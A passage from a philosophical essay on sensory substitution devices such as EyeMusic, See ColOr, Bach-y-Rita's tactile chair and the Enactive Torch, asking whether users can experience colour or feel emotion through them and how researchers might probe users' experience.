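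The first group took an average of 3.8 seconds to answer correctly after the sound ended, while the other group took 5.1. The first group also spent less time on the learning exercises, 53 minutes instead of 63, but completed more repetitions. The groups' accuracy during learning was similar. The study can't show which part of the teaching helped, but it shows that people can differ considerably in speed with the same device, code and sense organ.

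Moon and colleagues say that their measurements are not direct evidence of what participants experienced. Participants might answer faster because they have a clearer mental image or because they are quicker to apply the rule that high pitch means high up. A learner who pictures a square could also be just as accurate as one who only works out what the tones stand for.

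## Colour turned into sound

Someone who has never seen a square can check what The vOICe's tones stand for by feeling a square object, but she can't check colour by touch. Colour is the standard example of a proprietary property, one that only a single sense can present. Representationalists use such properties to explain why seeing a square differs from feeling one. They would have to revise that explanation if hearing could present colour too.

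Designers of sensory substitution devices have mostly left colour out. According to *Visual Echolocation Concept for the Colorophone Sensory Substitution Device Using Virtual Reality*, they often reduce it to black and white or to light intensity. A few devices convey colour, usually by giving each colour its own kind of sound.

### Colours as instruments

EyeMusic is a free phone app that conveys position and brightness in much the same way as The vOICe, but also sorts every pixel into one of six colours. *Perception of Graphical Virtual Environments by Blind Users via Sensory Substitution* explains that red, green, blue, yellow and white each have their own musical instrument, while black is silent. The version used there divides the picture into 24 by 40 cells. The version in *A self-training program for sensory substitution devices* uses 30 by 50 and takes its notes from a pentatonic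 scale, which has five notes to the octave. Both grids are much coarser than The vOICe's 64 by 64.

In one experiment, a choir stood for white and an organ for red. A white square to the left of an equally bright red one would therefore sound like the choir singing a chord and then the organ playing the same one, whereas The vOICe would play the same sound for both squares.

Because there are only six colours, scarlet and crimson are presumably both played on the organ, and an orange has to count as either red or yellow. Black is silent, so an image of a black cat on a black sofa produces no sound.

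That experiment, reported in *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound*, tested blind and sighted users on letters. With letters in a single colour, they reached an acuity of 20/800. With two colours they reached 20/400, which means they could make out details half the size. In earlier work with EyeMusic, Abboud and colleagues had measured how well people could tell the colours apart, and Levy-Tzedek and colleagues had marked the target of a movement in one colour and the point where the movement ended in another.

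The gain in acuity is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone experienced colour. A letter is easier to make out when a choir sings some of its parts and an organ plays the others. The contrast would help a listener just as much if she thought the choir stood for wood and the organ for metal.

Colorophone is a wearable device that works continuously instead of scanning one picture after another. In *Colorophone 2.0*, Osiński, Łukowska and colleagues (2021) describe how it turns the colours in front of a camera into natural-sounding stereo soundscapes, in which sounds seem to come from different places. They say it is still hard to build a device that conveys colour intuitively through sound.

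In *A computer vision-based sensory substitution device*, Gomez describes a similar system called See ColOr. The user touches a point on a tablet that shows the camera's picture, and hears an instrument that stands for the colour there. The sound seems to come from the coloured object. Gomez tested the system in Colombia with 25 blind people, many of them blind from birth. In one task, they turned in a swivel chair until they heard the sound for red, which meant they were facing a target.

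One participant who was born blind said that "knowing the colors through sounds is an experience beyond my imagination". This could mean that the person had begun to experience colours, or that it was wonderful to be able to find out which things were red.

### What the sound for red might represent

Fletcher, who had once seen, could draw on memories of colour when she used The vOICe, so the clearer case is someone who has none. Suppose that a woman blind from birth has used EyeMusic for years, and hears an organ when she points the camera at a tomato. Her experience might represent the tomato as red, or it might represent only an organ sound that happens to go with red things. Or she might hear the sound and use the rule she has learned to infer that the tomato is red, without experiencing it as red.

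These possibilities lead to different predictions. One test would be to tell her that an engineer has just swapped the instruments that stand for red and green.

| What she represents on hearing the organ | Does she still notice the sound? | Which colours seem most alike? | What happens when she learns of the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | Less and less | Those that look alike to sighted people | Things go on seeming to have the wrong colour for a while |
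| A sound that goes with red things | Yes | Those with similar instruments | Her experience stays the same |
| A sound, from which she infers redness | Probably | Whichever she has been told are alike | She changes her answers at once |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Fluent readers stop noticing the letters on a page, so she could stop noticing the sound even if she only inferred the colour from it. She might also keep giving the old answers after the swap because the inference had become a habit.

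A deeper problem with the similarity test is that her judgments could fit the colours even if she were comparing only sounds. Sighted people find orange more like red than like blue. If the code gave orange a blend of the instruments for red and yellow, the sounds would have the same pattern of similarities as the colours. If the code instead gave similar instruments to colours that look very different, her judgments could show whether she was comparing colours or sounds, but she could hardly learn from the sounds that red is like orange. She might know it from conversation, as many blind people do, but that would be knowledge about colours rather than an experience of them.

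Designers who want the sounds to match the colours must also choose which property of sound to use. *Aligning sensations* discusses whether colours correspond better to musical notes or to timbres, the qualities that distinguish one instrument from another, and mentions that some researchers have used pitch to convey colour. Pitch runs from low to high, whereas the hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. A simple scale of pitches would put red and purple at opposite ends, though they look alike. A designer could avoid this by spreading the hues over one octave, since notes an octave apart also sound alike.

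People blind from birth have some concept of red before they use any device. Ilic and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study that compared such concepts in sighted people and people blind from birth. In both groups, "cup" went with activity in one part of the front of the temporal lobe, and "freedom" with activity in another. "Red" went with activity in a third part, but only in the blind group. That part is connected to areas that handle knowledge not derived from the senses. A researcher could repeat the scans after a blind person had used EyeMusic for years, to see whether her brain now handled "red" more like "cup". If it did, that would suggest that colour had become less abstract for her, but not that she experienced it.

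### Colour in the right place

Sighted people see a red square's edge as the place where the red stops. Macpherson says they experience the shape *in virtue of* the colour, which she distinguishes from one experience merely causing another. She imagines a device that makes you experience a purple square whenever you see a green triangle. Seeing the triangle causes the experience of the square, but the square's edge is where the purple stops. Macpherson argues that when we experience one property in virtue of another in this way, both must seem to be in the same place.

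Vibration on the back and sound in headphones fail this condition because they do not seem to be where the object is. Macpherson therefore suggests that people blind from birth who use these devices may experience the shapes of distant objects without any quality that fills them in. A similar question may arise about bats, which can detect shape but not colour from echoes. She considers the idea that bats experience how well surfaces reflect sound, which would fill in shapes for them as colour does for us.

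Sounds that seem to come from the object, like those of See ColOr and Colorophone, are closer to meeting the condition. When a See ColOr user points at a plant, the instrument for green seems to play from where the plant is. But the plant might only seem to be making a sound, because experiencing a quality as located at an object is not enough to make it an experience of colour.

### Noordhof's argument

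Paul Noordhof argues in *Sensory Substitution and the Challenge from Acclimatisation* that someone who gets used to a device could be presented with colour without seeing. Applied to EyeMusic, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After enough practice, a device presents its user with properties of the things around her. Noordhof calls the process of getting used to it *acclimatisation*.
2. What an experience presents depends partly on how it is connected to things outside the perceiver. Philosophers call this view *externalism*.
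3. Colours are objective properties of things. They do not depend on anyone's visual experience.
4. The sounds that EyeMusic produces depend systematically on the colours of things.
5. A practised user's experience can therefore present her with colour.

Noordhof also denies that hearing with a device always becomes a kind of seeing. If the user is still hearing, then people can perceive colour through a sense other than sight.

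Macpherson challenges the first step with a thought experiment. She imagines a glove that turns tastes into pressure, on the little finger for salty, the ring finger for sweet, and so on. Someone who had never tasted anything could learn what each finger stood for. But Macpherson thinks she would probably only judge that something was sweet, because she couldn't learn from the pressure what sweetness is like. Shape is different, since users already know it from touch and can compare what they feel with the device's signal. Macpherson would bet that devices cannot substitute for proprietary properties, except perhaps in people who remember them.

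An externalist can reply that we can have an experience without knowing what it represents. Most philosophers would allow that a newborn can see colours, though it knows nothing about light or surfaces. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend heavily on acclimatisation. The organ sound is connected to red things in the same way for a beginner as for an expert. If that connection were enough, the beginner would be presented with redness on her first day, which is hard to believe. Practice must therefore do more than stop her noticing the sound, since readers also stop noticing the print. Until someone explains what else changes, Noordhof's opponents can maintain that the expert has only become quicker at working out the colours.

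The third step is controversial for other reasons. Some philosophers think that colours depend on how things look to perceivers. If they are right, hearing could not present colour as something independent of sight. Philosophers also disagree about whether colours depend on lighting. According to Mizrahi (2022), objectivists usually think they don't, because we recognise an object's colour when the light changes. Mizrahi argues that colours are objective but do depend on lighting.

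This matters for a device because a camera records the light that reaches it. Unless the software corrects for the lighting, EyeMusic might play a white shirt on the organ under a red lamp. On the usual objectivist view, the organ would then misrepresent the shirt's colour, or would convey only the colour of the light. On Mizrahi's view, it might represent the shirt's colour correctly. Either way, an externalist has to explain why the sound presents the colour of the shirt rather than the light or the number the camera assigns to a pixel, since the sound depends on all three. The same question arises about ordinary vision, so it is not a special objection to Noordhof, but he needs an answer that covers both.

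Even if his argument does not establish that hearing can present colour, Noordhof thinks the devices suggest that we should stop treating single properties as proprietary to a sense. Instead, the way a sense bundles properties together may be proprietary. Sight presents colours across a whole scene at once, whereas EyeMusic presents them a column at a time, together with pitch and timbre.

Macpherson reaches a similar conclusion about proprietary properties by a different argument. She counts perception with a device as a sense of its own, so if memory leads a late blind user to experience colour while using the device, sight is no longer the only sense in which people experience colour. But her argument depends on memory, while Noordhof's would also apply to people who have never seen.

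### Three options for representationalists

Suppose the woman with EyeMusic points her camera at the tomato while a sighted friend looks at it. A representationalist could accept that her experience of its redness is just like her friend's. This keeps the local version of representationalism, but it implies that someone can learn what red looks like from the sound of an organ. Dretske, who treated redness as something a blind person misses, would have to change his mind.

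This option also implies that two practised users must have the same experience of red even if one learned it as an organ and the other as a flute. They would hear different sounds, but their experiences would have to share something else. And if surgeons later gave the woman sight, she should learn nothing new about what red is like when she sees it. She might still fail to name it at once, for the reasons that make Molyneux's question hard to test with shapes. But if she then said that red was nothing like what she had experienced with the device, that would be good evidence against this option.

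With this option, the representationalist needs a new account of how the senses differ, because she can no longer say that only sight presents colour. Noordhof's idea about bundles could help. A seen square and a heard one might differ because colour, shape and other properties combine differently in each. That would be a difference in content, so representationalism allows it.

A representationalist could instead deny that the listener's experience represents colour, and say that she hears an organ and knows that it means red. Martin and Le Corre could agree, since they hold that experience with a device is purely spatial. Mirko Farina, reviewing the Macpherson collection, says that current devices do not provide their users with colours. EyeMusic does provide information about colour, so he is right only if he means the experience of colour.

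Anyone who takes this option needs a reason to treat colour differently from shape. EyeMusic's pitch depends on height much as its timbre depends on colour. If practice can turn the pitch into an experience of height, why can't it turn the timbre into an experience of red? One answer, suggested by Macpherson's point about touch, is that users can compare what they hear with a shape they feel, but have nothing to compare with the sound for red. An externalist might object that this explains only why colour is harder to learn. Representationalists who define representation by its connections to the world would then have to add a condition to their definition and show that ordinary colour vision meets it.

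It is still most plausible that the users studied so far do not experience colour. They told colours apart, recognised letters and found targets, but they could do all of this by distinguishing instruments. The tasks did not test whether they experienced the instruments as colours. Researchers could ask practised users whether they notice the timbre less than they used to, and test them after secretly swapping two instruments. Neither would prove that users experienced red, but if the timbre was just as noticeable after years of use, there would be little reason to think that they did.

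The remaining option is to accept that the listener's experience represents red but say that it still differs from seeing red, because what an experience is like also depends on how the sense presents the property. This is perhaps the most natural description of an expert who perceives the tomato as red but has no idea what red looks like. However, it gives up the claim that content alone determines what an experience is like. The difference between hearing red and seeing it would be a quality beyond what the experiences represent, the kind Block calls mental paint.

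The middle position allows for this difference as long as the listener counts as hearing. But it would be hard to defend if redness itself, and not just the instrument, seemed different to a user who learned it as an organ sound and one who learned it as a flute sound, since both are hearing.

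## Recognition without feeling

Someone might learn from EyeMusic that a tomato is red without experiencing its colour. Users of the vibrating chair and its successors also reported recognising things without feeling a response to them. According to Bach-y-Rita, trained blind users could describe the details of a wife's or girlfriend's face, but were deeply disappointed to find that it had no emotional effect on them.

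A sighted man usually feels something when he looks at his wife's face. If a blind man perceives his wife's face through vibration and feels nothing, that suggests the medium makes a difference but doesn't establish it. His lack of feeling may have little to do with touch, and it isn't obvious that affection is part of perceiving a face.

### Two students and an unknown number of partners

The reports come from Bach-y-Rita's chapter "Sensory Substitution and Qualia", which Noë and Thompson (2002) included in their collection *Vision and Mind*. The chapter first appeared in French in 1996, and Bach-y-Rita says he derived it from a book he published in 1995. By then the tactile system was more than 25 years old.

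The chapter mentions two cases in which blind university students examined Playboy centrefolds. They could describe the undressed women, but the pictures did not affect them as their sighted classmates had led them to expect. Bach-y-Rita doesn't say how many people explored a partner's face. He calls the disappointed users well trained, but elsewhere in the chapter suggests they may have felt nothing because they had practised for only a few hours.

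Later accounts made the finding sound more general. In 2003 Bach-y-Rita and colleagues wrote that experienced users "were very disappointed", and again gave no numbers. In *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*, Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues say that users "very often" report such an absence, but the paper describes only Bach-y-Rita's cases.

The original chapter also describes users who did feel something. Blind schoolchildren who perceived a candle flame for the first time were always pleased, especially when they blew on it and felt it flicker. A newly married student enjoyed following the baking of a cake. A man who had lost all sensation in his hands through leprosy wore a glove that relayed pressure from his fingertips to his forehead, and took great pleasure in touching his wife. Bach-y-Rita says that disappointment was more common than pleasure. The evidence shows only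 that some people recognised things without the feelings they had expected.

### Two meanings of "qualia"

Bach-y-Rita calls this an absence of qualia, and explains that he means emotional content. Philosophers normally use the word for the felt qualities of experience in general, such as how red looks or how a vibration feels. The users did have qualia in that sense, since they felt the pins or experienced a face in front of them. Bach-y-Rita also describes the experience as comparable to vision, "if not qualitatively identical", which would nearly contradict his claim that its qualia are missing if he were using the word as philosophers do.

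Emotions have a phenomenal character too, so a missing emotion is a missing quale in the philosophers' sense, but it is only one of many. A reader who overlooked this might think Bach-y-Rita had found people who perceived faces without experiencing them at all.

*Sensory Substitution: Limits and Perspectives* (Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues, 2004) uses "qualia" for the values and the quality of lived experience that go with the things we perceive. It mentions the lack of colour and the lack of value together, but they have different causes. The chair's signal contained no information about colour, though an engineer could add some. How much a face matters to someone has to come from the perceiver, because neither a camera's signal nor the light that reaches a sighted person's eye contains that information.

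### Practice, poor pictures and a late start

Bach-y-Rita's own explanation was that perception acquires emotional content slowly, as part of growing up. He compared the users to adults who learn a second language and feel no force in its swear words. He expected that blind babies who used a device for an hour a day or even less would develop the same feelings as sighted people.

Bach-y-Rita's evidence is that a blind infant using such a system smiled on perceiving its mother's approach. A mother can also be heard and smelled as she approaches, and he mentions no precautions against this. The 2003 article describes a blind infant who smiled on recognising a toy and reached for it, which may be a separate observation or a different version of the same one. In either case, the smile might show pleasure at recognising something. The adults had that pleasure too, but not the affection they hoped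 for.

People who gain sight through surgery provide better evidence that an early start matters. Suarez and colleagues describe S.B., who lost his sight at ten months and regained it at 52. He learned to recognise objects well and could tell the time from a clock within days. But the facial expressions he recognised conveyed no emotion to him, he disliked no colours, and sightseeing bored him. S.B. was using his eyes, so touch cannot explain why he felt so little. Lenay and colleagues conclude from similar reports about cataract patients that sensory substitution itself does not cause the lack of feeling.

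The comparison is good, but it adds fewer cases than it seems to. Bach-y-Rita, Lenay's group, and Deroy and Auvray all discuss people who gained sight after blindness, but they all cite the psychologist Richard Gregory, whose main study of the subject covered only one person, S.B.

The pictures may also have been too poor. Suarez and colleagues note that blind people using a tactile device averaged an acuity of 20/860 before training and 20/430 after it. Macpherson quotes a user of the chair who identified a woman called Betty and added that her hair was down, her glasses were off and her mouth was open. Someone can recognise a colleague from such features without making out the small movements around the eyes that make a smile look warm. In *Conveying facial expressions to blind and visually impaired persons*, Buimer, Bittner and colleagues (2018) tested a belt that represents other people's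 expressions by vibrations around the waist. The belt could help show whether users feel more when they know that the face in front of them is smiling.

A simpler test would be to show sighted men their wives' faces on White and colleagues' monitor, which displayed the same coarse pattern as the chair. If they too recognised the faces but felt nothing, the poor picture would be enough to explain Bach-y-Rita's reports.

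Lenay and colleagues propose a social explanation. People normally learn what things mean by sharing them with others, but each user was the only person in the room who perceived things in this way. Training couples or groups of friends together could test this explanation. It doesn't easily account for S.B.'s case, though, because he had just begun to share the visual world of everyone around him.

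### The smell of a rose

With vision, a better device might still bring the feelings back. Smell is a more revealing case because it carries so little information. Suarez and colleagues cite the psychologist Charles Spence's estimates that people take in about 40 bits per second by sight and 30 by hearing, but only 5 by touch and 1 each by taste and smell. Sight or hearing should therefore be able to carry everything the nose can detect.

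Suppose a device displayed all the information in a smell as a pattern of lights. Suarez and colleagues find it plausible that a practised user could identify a rose from the lights without getting any of the pleasure of smelling one. If so, neither a lack of information nor a lack of training explains why the pleasure is missing.

At a conference in 2013, Spence suggested that devices for flavour and smell might be of little use if they did not also reproduce the pleasure (reported by Connolly, Acosta Navas and colleagues in *Can normal non-sensory feelings be generated through sensory substitution?*). A blind person has good reason to want to know where the door is, even if she takes no pleasure in perceiving it, but it is harder to see why anyone would want a signal that identified chocolate and gave no pleasure.

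Spence is probably right about flavour, but smell has other uses. Macpherson lists the effects of losing it, which include lasting depression, less enjoyment of food and being unable to monitor one's own body odour. A neutral signal could solve the last problem and also warn of a gas leak.

The rose argument relies on a judgment about an untested device. People who had lost their sense of smell might enjoy the lights because they brought back memories of roses, and people who had never smelled anything might come to like them if they always appeared in a garden full of friends. But neither pleasure need be much like that of smelling a rose. Training might make a signal pleasant without reproducing the pleasure of the original sense.

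### What should a device reproduce?

Suarez and colleagues distinguish the *sensory content* of perception, such as shapes, colours and smells, from the *non-sensory feelings* that accompany it, such as familiarity, emotions such as love, pleasure and pain, and the sense that something is beautiful. They argue that sensory content does not determine these feelings. For example, people with Capgras syndrome see a close relative's face but have no feeling of familiarity, and conclude that the relative is an impostor.

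Users of devices do have such feelings, but about the signal rather than what it represents. Some users of The vOICe find some of its sounds beautiful, and wearers of the belt that points north have described its vibrations as pleasant. A rubbish bin may produce a lovelier soundscape than a lilac. In ordinary perception, by contrast, we take our pleasure in a painting to be about the painting itself. Practised users may come to experience objects as out in front of them while still taking pleasure in the sounds or vibrations rather than the objects.

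Suarez and colleagues argue that, besides helping people find doors and identify cups, designers should aim to provide pleasure, emotional connection and aesthetic experience, because users hope for these and miss them when they are absent. One option they consider is that a designer could program the device to recognise faces or landscapes and add a pleasant sound to them. But people's tastes differ, and the same person may enjoy a view one day and not the next. They prefer a system in which the user indicates that a scene ought to be pleasant, and the device adds a pleasing sound the next time that scene appears.

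They admit that the pleasure might then seem like the user's choice rather than a response to the scene. A man who arranged for a beautiful chord to accompany his wife's face might enjoy only the chord. An experimenter could test this by leaving the chord in place for several months and then removing it. If the face still pleased him, his pleasure would have moved from the sound to the face.

### Is the missing feeling a residual quality?

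Capgras syndrome and the rose might seem to supply examples of a residual quality, but Suarez and colleagues claim only that feelings can differ while *sensory* content stays the same. Representationalism concerns all the content of an experience. If S is its sensory content and V is whatever its feelings represent, the total content is:

C = S + V.

Two experiences can have the same S and differ in V, and representationalists would then expect them to differ in character.

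Their two main candidates for V are value and bodily changes, such as a quickening heart or relaxing muscles. If V is value, affection might present a face as lovable, and pleasure might present a smell as good. On either account, the blind husband's experience never had the same content as the sighted husband's, because it did not present the face as lovable or his own body as stirred.

Block's rule that representationalists may not postulate contents at will applies here too. The bodily account meets this standard better, since researchers can measure a heartbeat. But a heart can race in much the same way from fear and from delight, so bodily changes may not be enough to distinguish one feeling from another. The value account avoids this problem, but its defenders must explain when an experience of something as good or bad would be inaccurate. The smell of stew is less appealing after a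 large meal, though the stew is no worse. A representationalist could say that the smell presents the stew as good *for me now*, so the change in pleasure would be a change in content.

The rival view is that the feeling belongs to the medium itself. The pleasure of smelling a rose would be part of what smelling it is like, and would not represent anything about the rose or the body. Connolly and colleagues ask whether we would still have the same sense without such responses, and whether a device that didn't produce them would really have substituted for that sense. This view is most attractive for smell, which has a particularly strong connection with emotion.

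This view is less convincing for the faces. A blind man can presumably feel affection when he touches his wife's face with his fingers, so touch does not rule out affection. A defender of the view would have to blame something narrower, such as the code or the skin of the back. The other reports also suggest that people's histories may matter more than the sense organ. In *Making Senses*, Zimmer describes Joanne Syrja, who gradually went deaf and received an implant that electrically stimulates the auditory nerve. She had never been able to hear high frequencies, and she wept when she heard a bird sing for the first time.

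| Who | How the signal arrived | Earlier experience with the original sense | Reported feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind users exploring a partner's face | Camera to skin | Mostly none | Disappointment |
| Blind schoolchildren with a candle | Camera to skin | None | Pleasure |
| S.B. | His own eyes, after surgery | Ten months in infancy | Very little |
| Man with leprosy | Glove to forehead | Feeling in his hands, since lost | Great pleasure |
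| Joanne Syrja | Implant to the nerve of hearing | Years of partial hearing | Tears |

The two people who had lost a sense as adults or gradually responded strongly, even though their signals were artificial, while S.B. responded weakly to natural ones. The children are an exception, perhaps because they enjoyed making the flame flicker. The two who had lost a sense may also have been moved partly by getting something back, as well as by the birdsong or the touch. The blind users may have lacked a learned connection between the image and their feelings, or vibration may be unable to evoke emotion. Five anecdotes can't settle which is true, but they fit the first explanation better.

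### How to separate the two accounts

*Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* reports that the areas of the brain that process faces respond when people who have never seen hear the shapes of faces converted into sound. But Capgras syndrome shows that a person can recognise a face without feeling anything about it, so scanning these areas would not be enough to tell whether the listeners feel anything about the faces.

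Measurements of the body would be more useful. *Cognitive and Affective Assessment of Navigation and Mobility Tasks* describes a small study that recorded brain activity, heart rate and the skin's electrical response while visually impaired people found their way with a device or a white cane. Researchers could take the same measurements while users explored a partner's face. If a user felt nothing even though his body responded just as a sighted person's does, feelings could not consist only in representing those bodily changes.

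To test the value account, researchers would need to measure how much someone values an image without relying on what he says he feels. They could record how much effort he will make to perceive it again. Effort is an imperfect measure because using a device is itself tiring. *Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias* points out that blind people often give up in frustration, and that no theory yet predicts whether substitution will make an action more or less appealing.

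The best comparison would involve one person who perceived the same face through two codes, with equal detail, practice and effort, and with the same bodily response. If the face moved him through one code but not the other, the feeling would look like a residual quality. A representationalist could still say that the two experiences presented the face as valuable in different ways, but would need evidence for this beyond the difference in feeling.

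## The Enactive Torch and how to find out what users experience

To compare the same face through two codes, researchers would have to match everything the codes convey, and the user would have to describe any remaining difference. Both tasks are easier with a device that conveys very little, such as the Enactive Torch. This hand-held device measures the distance to whatever it points at and vibrates more strongly when the surface is nearer.

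*The Enactive Torch* (Estelle, Dayantri and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the device. Its sensor uses reflected light to measure distances from 10 centimetres to 12 metres. One motor vibrates against the palm, and a switch can send the signal to a second motor, which researchers can attach anywhere on the body. The parts cost about $500, and anyone can download the designs and software.

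### One distance at a time

A user who holds the Torch still can learn only how far away one surface is. In a paper also called *The Enactive Torch*, González Grandón and Zapata Fonseca (2018) explain that users have to move the device to find out how their surroundings are laid out, much as sighted people move their eyes.

Suppose someone faces a wall with an open doorway in it and swings the Torch from left to right. The vibration stays roughly constant along the wall, drops at the doorway and then returns. If the doorway has width w and is at distance d, it takes up an angle of:

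θ = 2 arctan(w / 2d).

A doorway 80 centimetres wide takes up about 23 degrees from two metres away, but only 11 degrees from four metres. To perceive its width, the user has to combine the distance to the wall with how far she turns her wrist.

The Torch's signal is simple, so representationalists have fewer differences in content to appeal to. It contains no colour or shading, and an experimenter can easily deliver the same distances in another way. The first version could send its output to sound equipment or to a rotating motor. One person could sweep the Torch across the same doorway twice, once feeling the motor and once hearing the sound, and say whether the doorway itself seemed different. She could also compare motors on the palm and the belly. The middle position predicts no difference in that case, because both are touch.

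### Froese and Spiers's diagnosis

Tom Froese and Adam Spiers proposed the Torch in 2007 because they thought the dispute about tactile vision had reached a stalemate. They point out that both sides rely on experimenters' descriptions of what users could do and what they said. O'Regan and Noë, Block and Prinz drew different conclusions from the same reports, and none of them seems to have tried the machine. Prinz said he hadn't, and called his view a "best guess".

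Froese and Spiers also blame the method. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that scientists should study consciousness from the outside, treating what people say about their experience as data to interpret. Froese and Spiers reply that researchers rely on their own experience anyway, since arguing about whether tactile vision is like seeing requires some idea of what seeing is like.

They therefore want researchers to learn to use the devices themselves, and to train in describing experience and in helping others describe it. They also propose a website where researchers would post their device designs and transcripts of users' reports. Expensive and complicated equipment makes this impractical, so they designed the Torch to be cheap and easy to copy.

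One of the two described using the Torch himself. After about an hour, corners and open doors had a distinctive pattern, which he said could be called "touching objects out there". When he swept the Torch across a nearby object, he felt resistance in his wrist, though the object was out of reach.

If his description is accurate, an experience can present things at a distance and still be like touch. That would support Block and count against Martin and Le Corre's view that the experience is not tactile. But "touching" may just have been the most convenient word for someone holding a vibrating handle.

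Trying the devices is unlikely to settle the dispute by itself. Block and Bourget can both see and hear, yet they disagree about whether seeing something overhead differs from hearing it there. Researchers who have defended a theory in print also have a stake in what they find. Publishing interview transcripts would probably help more, because readers on both sides could check what the interviewer asked and what users said.

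Froese and Spiers accept that training people to describe an experience changes it, but say that this only brings the original experience into focus. That is hard to accept in this case, because one of the disputed questions is whether users feel the vibration when they are not attending to it, and a trained observer who attends closely might produce the sensation he reports.

### Right answers without perceiving width

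An experiment with the Torch shows the limits of measuring performance as a way to avoid relying on users' reports. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) wanted to know whether it matters that users control their own movements. In early trials, Froese and Spiers had played back recorded vibrations, and users could not make sense of their surroundings. But playback removes both users' control and the information they get from how the vibrations match their movements, so these trials can't show which one matters.

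Froese and Ortiz-Garin solved this problem by fixing two Torches to one sliding bar. They tested 35 pairs of blindfolded people. One person in each pair slid the bar past two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other rested a hand on the second Torch and let the bar carry it along. Both felt the same vibration and then judged which object was wider.

The people who moved the bar were right 70.8 per cent of the time and their passive partners 72.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is close to the experiment needed to test Briscoe's account, in which someone feels where the sensor is without controlling it. The result seems to favour him, although the experiment measured accuracy and not whether the objects seemed to be "out there".

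But several participants said afterwards that they had counted during each vibration and compared the totals. If the bar moves at 4 centimetres per second, the narrow object produces 1.25 seconds of vibration and the wide one 2 seconds. Someone who counts can get the right answer without experiencing either object as having a width. An experimenter could prevent this by changing the bar's speed. At 8 centimetres per second, the wide object would produce one second of vibration, less than the narrow one does at the slower speed.

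Froese and Ortiz-Garin found out about the counting only because they asked, since the scores alone could not reveal it.

### What users compare it to

Kałwak, Reuter and colleagues (2018) observed in *Guidelines for quantitative and qualitative studies of sensory substitution experience* that debates about the devices had focused on the brain and behaviour. Reuter, Kałwak and colleagues (2025) later studied the experience itself, and *How to Probe Sensory Substitution Experience?* reports their three studies of people using the Torch. They combined qualitative and quantitative methods in a standardised environment so that they could generalise their results and still capture how experiences varied and changed.

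Participants reported visual and tactile qualities, but they also mentioned echolocation, hearing, a sense of space, a sense of orientation and experiences that crossed the senses. Reuter and colleagues conclude that the experience draws on visual and tactile qualities but is more than either.

The variety of answers suggests that researchers should not make people choose between sight and touch. But some of these answers may not describe what the experience is like. The Torch's motor can be audible, so people who mentioned hearing may have meant its noise. Most people have never deliberately navigated by echoes, so a comparison with echolocation may describe how the device works rather than what using it is like. The answer "sense of space" fits both Martin and Le Corre's view and Block's.

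### Questions and expectations that suggest an answer

In González Grandón and Zapata Fonseca's study, 13 blindfolded adults used the Torch to follow sounds through a maze of obstacles. They then filled in *The User Experience Questionnaire*, in which participants rate how far they agree with 16 statements. One statement is that using the device was "like 'seeing'", but there is no equivalent statement for touching or hearing. Participants describe the experience in their own words only after they have read and rated all of the researchers' statements.

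It would be better to ask the open question first. The ratings could then include matching statements about touching, hearing and even smelling. If many people agreed that the Torch was like smelling, their agreement that it was like seeing would mean little. Sighted learners rated The vOICe as fairly visual before training began, which shows why such a baseline is needed. The questionnaire repeats one statement, apparently by mistake, but the repetition is useful because people who answer it differently the second time are probably not answering carefully.

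Experimenters can also influence people before asking them anything. The name "Torch" suggests a light for seeing in the dark, and Froese's laboratory in Okinawa writes on OIST's *Enactive Torch* page that the device delivers the sense of "sight". Researchers could measure the effect of such descriptions by telling half the participants that the device helps people see and the other half that it extends their reach. The interviewers should not know which description each person heard. If people's reports matched what they had been told, the reports would be poor evidence about the experience.

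A fake signal would provide another check. The 2026 Torch has a manual mode that produces the vibration for any chosen distance, even with no object there. Users would soon notice that a constant vibration was fake, but an experimenter could vary it or replay another person's session. If people reported objects in front of them just as often with the fake signal as with the real one, expectation would probably explain their reports.

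### Mental images and borrowed words

Sighted people often picture their surroundings when they can't see them. Someone feeling for a light switch at night may picture the wall, though she finds the switch by touch. A blindfolded participant who calls the experience of using the Torch visual may be describing this kind of mental picture.

Comparing the Torch with a stick would help. *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* describes an experiment in which 27 students judged whether they could fit through openings between 40 and 75 centimetres wide. They used the Torch in one condition and a wooden rod about 1.2 metres long in another. Researchers could repeat this and ask how visual each experience was. Hardly anyone thinks a rod gives people sight, so if the two got similar ratings, imagery would probably explain both. A higher rating for the Torch would be more interesting, though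 the Torch might just prompt more vivid images.

People blind from birth pose a different problem for interviewers, because they learn words such as "see" and "bright" from sighted people and may attach their own meanings to them. *Participatory Design Using Sensory Substitution Devices with Tactile and Audio Feedback* describes a blind woman, TC, who sometimes felt her eyes "pulled" towards bright places such as windows. She associated this physical sensation with sight, and found EyeMusic unhelpful because it did not produce the sensation. If she called some other device visual, a sighted interviewer could easily misunderstand her.

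Interviewers can avoid visual words by asking for comparisons. A blind participant could find the same doorway by hand, with a cane, by listening for echoes, and with the Torch, and then say which two experiences were most alike. With enough of these judgments, researchers could draw a map of similarities like the quality spaces Weger uses. If the Torch were close to the cane on the map, that would support the dominance view. If it were far from everything else, the experience would seem partly new, but the map could not show that it was visual. The researchers would also have to make the methods equally difficult, or participants might group them by effort.

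### When a question brings the vibration back

Asking a practised user about the vibration draws her attention back to it. Asking after the session avoids this, but she then has to rely on memory and may remember the doorway better than the vibration.

An experimenter could instead change something about the vibration that doesn't matter for the task. Estelle and colleagues' Torch lets researchers adjust the frequency of the vibration as well as its strength. Suppose the frequency changed while someone was looking for a doorway, but the strength still depended on distance. If the vibration had faded from her experience, she should be less likely than a beginner to notice the change.

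If a practised user missed the change, that would not prove she had stopped feeling the vibration. People absorbed in a task often overlook things in plain view, and she might have felt the vibration throughout without keeping track of its frequency. To allow for this, the experimenter could give beginners a second task that kept them equally busy. If the beginners still noticed the change more often than practised users did, distraction alone would not explain the difference.

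The test also requires enough practice for the vibration to fade from awareness. *The Unfolding Space Glove* describes people wearing a device that conveys objects' positions through vibrations on the hand. After two hours, their statements did not indicate distal attribution, but did suggest that they were starting to locate things beyond the hand. One early user of the vibrating chair trained for 150 hours. The people in the maze had about half a minute to learn the Torch and at most 35 minutes to use it. Because the Torch is small and fairly cheap, participants could take one home and practise for weeks while researchers asked them the same open question at regular intervals.
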